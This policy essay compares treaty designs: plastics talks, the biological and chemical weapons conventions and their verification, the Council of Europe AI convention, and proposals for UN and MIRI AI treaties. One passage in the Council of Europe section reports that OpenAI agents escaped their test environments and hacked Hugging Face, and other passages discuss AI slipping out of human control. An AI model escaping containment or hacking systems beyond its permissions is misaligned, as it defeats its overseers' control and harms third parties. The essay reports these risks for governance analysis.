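### A thin treaty now, or a stronger one among fewer states

In *Is a Plastics Pollution Treaty still within reach?*, John Scanlon, a former UN official who watched the Geneva talks, proposes a thinner treaty, with binding rules on the less disputed subjects, non-binding language on the rest, and perhaps optional protocols later. Governments would have a permanent forum, and the treaty could grow as the ozone agreements did. Scanlon also points out that the opponents include China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so other countries cannot dismiss them as a few spoilers.

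WWF thinks a plastics treaty without global rules would repeat the failures of climate policy. Its *In Crisis Lies Opportunity* argues that such a treaty would add nothing, because countries already take voluntary measures against plastic waste. Pacific Environment's *Where will plastic diplomacy go from here?* adds that a weak treaty could draw resources away from better efforts, and that having no treaty yet leaves room for a stronger one.

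Ian Johnstone and Joshua Lincoln take a middle position in The Global Observatory. They accept that any plastics treaty will need strengthening, but warn that later improvements cannot make up for an "anemic start". They want the original text to provide for national reports, independent scientific advice, a compliance committee, majority voting and a procedure for tightening obligations, instead of leaving such details to the COP.

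By that standard, the drafts so far are a poor basis for a treaty that grows:

- **Scope.** The ozone convention covered any activity likely to damage the ozone layer, so states could add limits on CFCs without changing its purpose. If the plastics treaty excludes production, its parties would probably have to amend the scope before they could limit production under it.
- **Voting.** Under the December 2024 draft, the first COP would have to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, which is how the climate parties ended up without a voting rule. In Geneva about 120 countries proposed putting a two-thirds vote in the treaty itself. Cordano's letter of July 2026, summarised in IISD's *Chair of Plastic Pollution Treaty Talks Updates on Intersessional Progress* (2026), again envisages preparing the COP's rules after the treaty is adopted.
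- **Data.** The August 2026 version of Cordano's paper left out data on production and consumption, according to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* (2026). Without them, governments would find it hard to tell whether the treaty was reducing the problem. The European air convention began with weak duties too, but it had good measurements.

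Scanlon's proposal is reasonable if governments can correct these faults. A thin treaty that excluded production and kept a veto over every later decision would probably stay thin.

The alternative is for willing countries to proceed without the others. *Back to Basics* (2026), by the environmental campaign group EIA, suggests a separate treaty modelled on the Mine Ban Treaty, a protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, or a move to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote.

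A separate treaty could work well for regulating products. WWF argues that common bans across half the world's markets might be enough to change what manufacturers make everywhere. Customs officers can stop a banned product at the border even if the exporting country has not joined. Limits on production are harder, because factories could expand in countries outside the treaty. Members would need trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, and these would have to cover a material found in almost everything they import.

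The Basel Convention already regulates some plastic waste. In 2019 its parties amended its annexes to extend the consent procedure to most mixed and contaminated plastic waste, and the new rules applied from January 2021. A protocol could build on those rules, but the convention's subject is waste, so governments would probably have the same argument about production there.

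## Chemical and biological weapons: verification written in at once or left for later

The dispute over plastics is partly about whether governments can strengthen a thin treaty after adopting it. Two weapons treaties provide evidence on this question. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a short ban without inspections, and its parties have been discussing how to add them since 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, is a comprehensive treaty that included inspection rules from the start.

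The BWC's parties have followed the strategy of a framework convention, agreeing on what they could and leaving the hardest part, verification, for later. But the BWC's drafters did not design it as a framework convention. It bans a whole class of weapons outright and has no procedure for adopting protocols.

### A ban without inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, since few armies relied on them. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted separate treaties for the two kinds of weapon in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in March 1975, less than seven years after the British proposal.

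The BWC left chemical weapons to later negotiations. Article IX commits the parties to continue those negotiations, an objective that the preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention recalls. Governments took another twenty years to reach an agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) probably could not have included inspections in 1972, because the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors. Under the treaty, a government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

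The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the beginning by expanding a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, the first in 1989. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude from this that an international AI agreement would probably need effective verification.

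### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the BWC's parties asked a group of experts whether a ban on biological weapons could be verified. The experts examined 21 measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but some combinations might help. In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began in January 1995.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites, partly at random, and investigated suspected violations.

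The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said no rewording could save it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose biodefence secrets and companies' proprietary information. Supporters replied that the protocol only had to make cheating harder and riskier. They also found the complaint about weakness hard to accept, because American negotiators had pressed for less intrusive visits. The group worked by consensus and few governments wanted a protocol without the United States, so the talks stopped.

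### The working group created in 2022

The parties did not seriously take up verification again until December 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which covers seven subjects, including verification and scientific cooperation, and requires consensus. Governments hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not.

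By late August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text at some level, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because governments are treating the text as a package deal, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains.

On verification, even full agreement would mainly produce another working group, not inspections. The parties would set up the group at their 2027 review conference. Under the October 2025 draft, it would study compulsory declarations, on-site checks and a possible new organisation, then report by consensus to the following review conference. That conference is due in 2032, 38 years after the parties first gave a group a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

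Governments disagree about the new group's task too. Some delegates insist that only a binding system can verify anything, while the United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Verification is also being negotiated alongside trade in biological technology, where importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell to them and exporters want to keep the final say. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions.

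Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process might collapse without an agreement. The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and the group had five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI could greatly increase the danger from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

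The BWC has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Its support unit has four full-time staff, and the 2025 draft would add three.

### Seventeen years to a chemical weapons treaty

Governments set up a working group on chemical weapons in Geneva in 1980. The talks moved slowly until 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Meanwhile, Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians had shown that the danger was real.

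Negotiators tested some of the rules before adopting them. The 1992 papers of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, include a Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection. They also include a complete draft treaty from Australia, which helped break the remaining deadlocks. Governments finished the text that September.

The CWC needed 65 ratifications and entered into force in April 1997, 17 years after the working group began. The BWC banned biological weapons much faster, but the Soviet programme shows that the ban could do little to stop a government determined to cheat.

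### Declarations, schedules and inspections

A government that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It must then destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and update those declarations every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff in The Hague, checks the declarations, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises its work.

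How closely the OPCW monitors a chemical depends mainly on which of three lists, called schedules, it is on. The drafters chose the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no use except in weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold one tonne in total, under regular inspection |
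| 2 | Some commercial uses, usually in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declarations above low thresholds; inspections at 48 hours' notice |
| 3 | Large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes, at 120 hours' notice |

Inspectors can also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making weapons.

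Routine inspections check whether a declared site matches its declaration. For sites that a government may be hiding, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which some draft AI treaties have taken as a model. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the annex on verification, they work like this:

1. Any party can request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, giving the reasons for its suspicion.
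2. The OPCW notifies the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.
4. The accused government must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment.
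5. The inspectors report their findings to all the parties, and the Council decides what to do about them.

An inspection therefore goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Under a consensus rule, the accused government could have blocked it alone.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources or provoking a request in return, and an inspection that found nothing could help a guilty government. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

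### A ban defined by purpose

The CWC defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a fixed list of poisons. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

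The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, as well as common chemicals turned into weapons. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because countries need large amounts of it to treat water and make plastics, but a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they don't change what the treaty forbids.

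A short treaty can also do this. The BWC has stated the same test in a single sentence since 1972, and that test applies to microbes that scientists engineered decades later. The CWC's detailed lists make such a ban easier to check, because inspectors cannot observe intentions but can find out whether a factory has more of a listed chemical than its government declared.

Governments can still disagree about which purposes are legitimate. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The CWC's parties argued for years over whether the treaty's law enforcement exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 they decided by vote that the exception did not allow police to use them as aerosols.

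### Changing the lists without ratification

The CWC's main text is very hard to amend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XV, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment and none may vote against it. Every government that voted in favour must then ratify it. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including any change to the schedules, have an easier route:

1. A party proposes a change, and the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
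2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change, the parties have 90 days to object. If none does, they have approved it.
4. If anyone objects, the full conference of the parties decides at its next session. It can do so by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.
5. The change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

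One objection can delay a change but, unlike under the 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, cannot defeat it. As with the ozone adjustments, a government that opposed the change is still bound by it. The drafters excluded the detailed rules on challenge inspections from this procedure, so the parties can change those rules only by a full amendment.

The parties used the procedure for small changes to revise the verification rules in 1999 and 2005, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. They first used it to change the schedules in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. Soviet chemists had developed these agents in secret, and the CWC had always banned them as weapons, even when they were not listed.

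In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made a rival proposal. The convention's member states adopted versions of both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

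This took about 20 months from the first proposal, far less time than many amendments that need ratification. The purpose test mattered more than this speed, because it already banned the Novichoks when attackers used them in 2018.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden weapons

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly Russian and American. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, completing the destruction of all declared stocks. Both had missed the original deadline of 2007 and its extension to 2012. Even Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, missed its 2007 deadline.

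Some of this would have happened without the treaty. In 1985 the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons. But the CWC also required governments to give up newer weapons and let foreign inspectors watch the destruction, which probably neither Moscow nor Washington would have done alone.

The treaty has worked less well against hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it concealed part of its programme, and its forces continued to use sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, but their findings did not stop the violations. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights.

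The Salisbury attack came less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain linked them to Salisbury and to the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

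### How much did treaty design matter?

The end of the Cold War helped the chemical negotiators, but it cannot fully explain why only they succeeded, because the biological protocol talks also took place after it. Timing within the post-Cold War period mattered too. Governments finished the CWC in 1992, when Moscow and Washington were cooperating unusually well, while the biological protocol was ready for a decision in 2001, when the Bush administration was sceptical of arms control in general.

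Industry also made a large difference. Chemical companies helped governments design inspections that the companies could accept. The CWC restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. They lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary. Drug companies were more worried about inspectors seeing valuable strains and production methods, and the biological protocol offered them little in return.

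Biological weapons are also much harder to detect through inspections than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal usually requires tonnes of material, but a laboratory can keep a small sample of bacteria and grow a dangerous quantity in days or weeks, using the same equipment as a vaccine plant. Staff could sterilise that equipment well within the 108 hours that the CWC allows before inspectors enter a suspected site.

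Inspectors can uncover a large biological weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors much wider powers than any treaty does. They discovered that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 the government admitted that it had made biological weapons. But this took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions.

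Treaty design probably had a smaller effect, by changing what states could bargain with. In the chemical talks, the United States and the Soviet Union could each offer to give up weapons in return for inspecting the other. By 1995 the BWC's parties had already promised not to have biological weapons, so they had nothing comparable to trade for inspections. Developing countries feared a similar loss of leverage in the pandemic talks.

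The BWC's history supports Matz-Lück's warning that whatever keeps a duty out of the first treaty will often keep it out of the second. In 1972 governments feared foreign inspectors and doubted that inspections could work for biological weapons. The United States raised much the same objections in 2001.

However, insisting on verification in 1972 would probably have delayed a biological weapons treaty for decades. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in preventing these weapons from becoming widespread. This claim is hard to test, because most armies never had much use for them. But the ban has made it difficult for any government to have such weapons openly, and the Soviet Union had to hide a programme it could otherwise have run legally.

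## The Council of Europe convention and proposals for a UN framework convention on AI

The first international treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It has no inspectors either. The organisation's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China, India and Russia did not take part. Researchers have proposed a wider framework convention, and in September 2026 Singapore asked governments to consider one under the United Nations.

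### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each is a short article that requires governments to take measures but sets no numerical targets or deadlines.

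The most concrete duty is in Article 16, on risk assessment, which requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must reflect the severity and likelihood of harm and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. But the article leaves governments to decide which systems need an assessment, who carries it out and how much risk is too much. Each government must also assess whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but it can comply without banning any.

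People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to challenge its use and complain to an authority. Each party must designate a body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to the conference of the parties (COP) within two years of joining.

Many of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose existing law already meets them does not have to do anything new. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention. Under the draft decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would carry it out exclusively through its existing law, chiefly the AI Act of 2024, so joining would require almost no change.

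### Companies, security and research

Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, must follow the convention in full. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. It must declare its choice and can change the declaration at any time. This arrangement was a compromise between the EU, which wanted to cover companies, and the United States and some others, which wanted a treaty about the public sector.

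Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exclusion matters because advanced AI can cause harm before its developer releases it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The convention's text does not settle whether it covers such tests. One government could argue that it does because a break-in threatens people's privacy, while another could treat the incident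 as an ordinary computer crime.

### A framework without protocols

The convention has no article on protocols. In an early draft of the preamble, the Council of Europe envisaged "further binding or non-binding instruments" for AI in specific sectors. The final preamble mentions only "further instruments", and the tasks of the Conference of the Parties include considering possible "supplementation" of the convention. The convention does not list subjects for further instruments, set a deadline for them or require the parties to negotiate them.

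The omission does not legally prevent governments from adding protocols. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has a very similar clause on supplementation, and governments have since negotiated two protocols to it. The Council's 1997 convention on biomedicine, by contrast, expressly provides for protocols, and the first, a ban on human cloning, opened for signature nine months later.

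In the AI convention, "framework" seems to mean that national law will supply the detail. The Council of Europe used the word the same way in its 1995 convention on national minorities, which has never had a protocol. The first addition to the AI convention, which the negotiating committee adopted in November 2024, was a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights.

The convention will be difficult to change formally. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, and there is no quicker procedure like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments for ozone-depleting substances. The COP must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, the same requirement that left the parties to the climate convention without a voting rule.

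The Council of Europe convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council. Ten parties signed it on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but none of them had ratified it by June 2025.

### Whether it is an empty framework

The convention's defenders point out that its duties are binding without any later protocol. A party with no law on AI would have to create risk assessments, a complaints procedure and an oversight body. General wording may also last longer than detailed rules because AI changes so quickly. Flexibility over how to regulate private companies brought in signatories, above all the United States, that would probably have refused a stricter text.

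Villalobos and Maas call the convention a significant achievement but find serious gaps in it. They object to its exceptions for companies, security, defence and work before deployment, and to its lack of attention to risks from the most advanced models. They also consider most of its duties redundant, because international law already protects the same rights. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the provisions in a late draft were very general and largely declarative.

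Villalobos and Maas also regard the convention as closed, while *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes it as open to all countries. Both descriptions have some basis, since any country may ask to join, but one that did not take part in the negotiations needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Villalobos and Maas expect many countries to stay away anyway because they had little say in the text. India has never joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, partly for that reason.

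The convention requires governments to address the risks that private companies create and lets them choose only how to do so, so the critics slightly overstate their case about companies. But the phrase "appropriate measures" is so loose that a government could probably comply by issuing voluntary guidelines.

The convention has substantive content for a government that uses AI to decide who receives welfare or whom the police should watch, but very little for one worried about what an AI company might build next year. No protocol is planned to address that concern. The concessions to the United States may also have achieved less than they seemed to, because the United States has signed several other treaties that it never ratified, including the tobacco convention.

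### Nine possible protocols and one urgent one

Cass-Beggs and colleagues work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. They want a worldwide framework convention with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. The convention would contain principles and a COP, and would leave most other institutions to the protocols so that states could agree on it quickly. They suggest nine protocols as illustrations:

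| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits | Access to AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods such as vaccines; sharing the income from AI |
| Reduce the risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation of people's beliefs; military use |
| Decide legitimately | Joint decisions on future AI; worldwide discussion of human-level and possibly sentient AI |

They would start with public safety, meaning the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. The harm could be catastrophic and might come within a few years, and they think governments will agree more easily on avoiding disaster than on dividing money.

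Under the safety protocol, no state could allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use AI that posed an unacceptable risk to the world, unless the international community had authorised it. States would also have to enforce common standards and let monitors check relevant AI facilities. The rules for a particular system would depend on its assessed risk:

| Tier | Global risk | Rule |
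|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

Five institutions would operate this system, which would work roughly as follows:

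1. A scientific commission estimates the risk from each type of AI system. It uses tests of dangerous capabilities and cruder indicators such as the computing power used in training.
2. A political council decides how much risk is acceptable and sets the boundaries between the tiers.
3. An agency writes the licensing standards for tier two and accredits national bodies to apply them. It also monitors states and companies, and recommends penalties.
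4. The joint laboratory develops tier-three systems when the council authorises them. Having one laboratory is meant to prevent a race in which competitors cut corners on safety.
5. An adjudicator settles disputes.

If scientists disagree about how risky a system is, regulators would use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. A company that thought its model was safer than those estimates implied would have a reason to improve the science of measuring risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas of tolerable risk from other industries, such as the usual requirement that a nuclear plant have less than a one in 10,000 chance of severe core damage each year. Nuclear engineers can base that figure on long experience with parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on AI escaping human control, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the methods for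 assessing that risk are at an early stage.

The tiers are meant to work however the technology develops. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, few systems would go beyond tier two, and international rules could focus on problems such as the theft of powerful models. If AI advances quickly without reliable controls, many of the most advanced systems would move to the joint laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful systems it could. In either case, the council could move the boundaries between tiers, much as the ozone parties can tighten existing limits. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't specify how the council would vote, and the climate talks show how much voting rules matter.

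The proposed safety protocol includes prohibitions, licences, monitoring and a court, which is nearly everything one would expect in a comprehensive treaty. The framework convention would mainly add a statement of aims and a place to negotiate the other eight protocols. The proposal calls for both texts as soon as possible, with every country accepting the aims while a core group adopts the protocol. This division could help countries without advanced AI take part. It doesn't make the hardest agreement any easier to reach, because the core group would need to include the United States and China, and both would have to let an international laboratory take over their most valuable research.

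The protocol must eventually constrain every country capable of building dangerous AI, so states that remain outside it are a further problem. In the fast scenario, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would keep these states from obtaining the necessary computing power. That would be much harsher than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and it would require methods for detecting how people use computing power, which do not yet fully exist. They acknowledge this gap and admit that they have no settled answer to how states could be persuaded to accept such limits.

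### A hybrid convention with early verification

Villalobos and Maas fear that without a single convention, two rival sets of rules will develop. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety while keeping the obligations light enough to preserve their lead. China might lead a group of developing countries that wanted strict duties to share the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. A framework convention could include something for both groups, but Villalobos and Maas think it would probably fail if it contained only general duties.

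They propose a hybrid convention with detailed rules wherever governments already agree. They cite two UN resolutions of 2024 as evidence of common ground, including a shared commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They also see growing support for "red lines", and suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, may have goals their developers did not intend, or could be widely misused.

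This is the weakest part of Villalobos and Maas's proposal. Governments can all vote for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI because the phrase commits them to nothing specific. A ban on systems that plan far ahead, by contrast, would affect the AI agents that companies are competing to build. The main text might contain less about advanced AI than Villalobos and Maas hope if negotiators include only rules that governments genuinely agree on.

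The other suggestions address particular failures of earlier frameworks. An existing or new institution should start verifying compliance immediately, since the risks of AI are likely to grow as the technology advances. If states will not accept full verification, the convention should at least set up a basic system that the COP can develop without a protocol. Under the European air convention, governments cooperated on monitoring before they agreed on limits, which shows that this approach can work for measurement, but inspecting companies' most secret projects would be much harder.

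They would also write a list of future protocols into the convention and oblige states to negotiate them, perhaps within fixed periods. States could add new problems to the list. A list would at least prevent governments from spending years deciding whether to negotiate, as they have on autonomous weapons. But states obliged to negotiate may still take decades to agree, as they did on chemical weapons. The plastics and pandemic talks both overran their deadlines.

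Finally, Villalobos and Maas want economic incentives. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with common standards for managing AI risk, and could reserve certain benefits of AI for states that follow the rules, much as members of nuclear treaties get help with civilian nuclear power. Companies in countries outside the treaty might then comply in order to sell to its members.

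They cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, as evidence that such incentives work. That study found that trade and finance treaties generally achieved their aims while most others did not. This does not quite show that adding trade rules to a safety treaty would make it succeed, since states may comply with trade treaties because they want the trade. The ozone agreements are better evidence. Even so, incentives would have the least effect on the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both have very large domestic markets and already possess advanced AI.

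### One instrument with six annexes

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose something less ambitious from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. They want the UN to bring scattered initiatives together in a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework instrument with six annexes:

- a common framework for testing the most advanced models
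- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information, covering elections and the labelling of synthetic media
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for AI in public administration
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible
- a paper on options for the UN's future AI institutions

The annex on access responds to a very unequal distribution of infrastructure. Camelli and de Mooij report that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub, and that 118 are excluded from existing international initiatives. They suggest shared regional facilities and a voluntary fund. On national rules, they want common documentation and a way for countries to recognise each other's standards, while leaving each country free to regulate as it wishes.

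Under the proposed 24-month timetable, governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline, a year collecting evidence and drafting, and six months negotiating a final text for the General Assembly. The Global Dialogue, an annual UN meeting on AI governance first planned for July 2026, would lead the work, with advice from the UN's new scientific panel.

The Roadmap looks like a framework convention but would probably not be a treaty. Camelli and de Mooij do not propose ratification, and the annexes range from guidelines to an options paper. They describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" for exchanging ideas rather than drafting binding treaties, and it gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue would therefore need a stronger mandate even to negotiate the text they want, and governments would need another process to make the testing framework legally binding.

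One argument is that climate, migration and pandemic policy advanced only once states had combined scattered initiatives in one agreement with annexes. The evidence for this is limited. The climate convention's annexes fixed a division between countries that slowed later talks, and no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until governments finish its annex. However, a non-binding Roadmap would not have to wait for ratifications, and a common method for testing models could be useful before any treaty exists.

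### Singapore's call and the steps since

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026). His wording is more tentative than the article's headline, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He offered no draft and did not ask the Assembly to open negotiations.

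Balakrishnan worried that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that criminals or terrorists could use AI to make biological or other weapons, and that AI could disrupt politics, society and the economy. He thought it was too late to halt development because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. A new institution might set common technical standards, as existing UN bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy.

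He also wanted every state to have a say, including those without advanced models or much money. Small countries have an obvious interest in this, which helps explain why he preferred the UN to an agreement among a few powers.

IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan had asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" at the Asia Society in New York the day before, giving the law of the sea and climate change as examples. The treaties on those two subjects have almost opposite designs. His speech to the Assembly pointed towards the climate model, but he does not seem to have committed Singapore to a detailed design.

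Other governments took similar positions. President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common international legal framework for AI. That week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

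The United States had already made its opposition clear. On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States was willing to make a deal with China on AI incidents, but this would be much narrower than a convention in which small states would help write the rules.

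The UN's work on AI can easily divide governments. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft covered only non-military AI and did not propose a convention. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it would influence another UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds.

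The vote is a poor measure of support for a treaty. Norway voted against the draft two months after leading the call for binding oversight, and Russia, which sponsored the draft, had just helped block negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the split somewhat resembles the one Villalobos and Maas feared, with the United States and many of its allies on one side and countries such as Cuba, which wanted developing states to help set the rules, on the other.

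None of these steps is a mandate to negotiate. If the General Assembly adopted one in December 2027 and the talks went as quickly as those on the climate convention, a framework would enter into force around March 2031. It would then contain only general duties unless governments had written specific ones into the main text or negotiated a protocol alongside it.

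## Draft treaties that would set detailed AI limits at once

Some researchers want a treaty that sets specific limits on AI from the start. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and discuss the precedents for each. They define superintelligence as AI that is much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before building it, and that this could lead to human extinction.

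An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied more on a central international authority to verify compliance. The November 2025 text leaves most verification to the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

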